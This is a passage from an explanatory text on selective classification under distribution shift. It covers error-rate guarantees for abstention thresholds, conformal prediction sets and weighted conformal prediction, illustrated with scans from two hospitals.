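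Confidence also may not fall when the input contains less information. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) tested Google's Gemini model with a third of the usual video frames. The model's confidences changed only modestly, although more confident answers were still more reliable. A user could still find a useful threshold, but would need labelled examples with the reduced frames to do so.

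One response is to reject unfamiliar inputs as well as uncertain ones. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) points out that even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs keeps the classifier's mistakes on familiar ones. A detector also rejects inputs the classifier would have got right. Heng and Soh (2025), whose work the video study summarises, combined an input's distance from the training data with the logits, and found that the combined score held up better under covariate shift.

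### Guarantees that assume no shift

Some methods choose the threshold to guarantee a limit on the error rate among the answers. *ShiftGuard* (2026) describes how Geifman and El-Yaniv did this in 2017 with a binomial confidence interval on the calibration set. If the threshold is fixed in advance and 24 of 600 answers are wrong, we can be 95% confident that the true error rate is at most about 5.6%. The guarantee doesn't cover the new scanner, where the error rate is 22%, because the 600 answers came from a different distribution.

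*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) tested thresholds meant to keep the error rate on CIFAR-100 at or below 15%. The guarantees failed as corruption increased. Stricter confidence levels seem to have left some room for mild shifts because they set a more cautious threshold. According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a guarantee that holds under arbitrary shift must either assume something about the shift or allow the system to abstain on some inputs.

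Conformal prediction gives a different guarantee. Instead of one answer, it outputs a set of classes that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The simplest version works as follows:

1. For each of $n$ labelled calibration examples, compute a score, such as one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the right class.
2. Sort the scores and take the one at position $0.9(n+1)$, rounded up. With 999 examples, this is the 900th smallest.
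3. For a new input, include every class whose score is no higher than this cutoff.

The guarantee holds even if the classifier is miscalibrated, as long as the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable. This means that their order carries no information, as when all of them are independent draws from the same distribution. Shift breaks this condition. Suppose the sets contain the right class for 95% of sharp scans and 75% of grainy ones. With three sharp scans for every grainy one, they contain it for 90% of scans overall, as guaranteed. At the second hospital, where the proportions are reversed, they contain it for only 80%. On ImageNet-A, the zero-shot image models' sets also contained the right class less often than intended.

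Even without shift, the guarantee covers all inputs together, while an abstaining system needs one for the inputs it answers. Suppose the system answers only when the set contains a single class, and this happens for 600 of 1,000 inputs. All 100 permitted misses could fall among those 600, which would make the error rate among the answers 17%.

Under covariate shift, weighted conformal prediction restores the coverage guarantee. It weights each calibration score by the density ratio $w(x)$, so grainy scans count for more at the second hospital. The cutoff then rises until the prediction sets contain the right class for 90% of the new mix of scans. The guarantee requires the true ratio, and using an estimate brings back the problems of importance weighting.

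The weighted version also counts the new input's own weight, as if its score were infinitely high. If that weight is more than 10% of the total, no finite cutoff is high enough, so the set must include every class. For example, if 1% of 500 calibration scans are grainy and 75% of a new hospital's scans are, a grainy scan from that hospital has a weight of 75 out of a total of 575, or 13%. The method then returns every possible diagnosis, which amounts to referring the scan to the radiologist.
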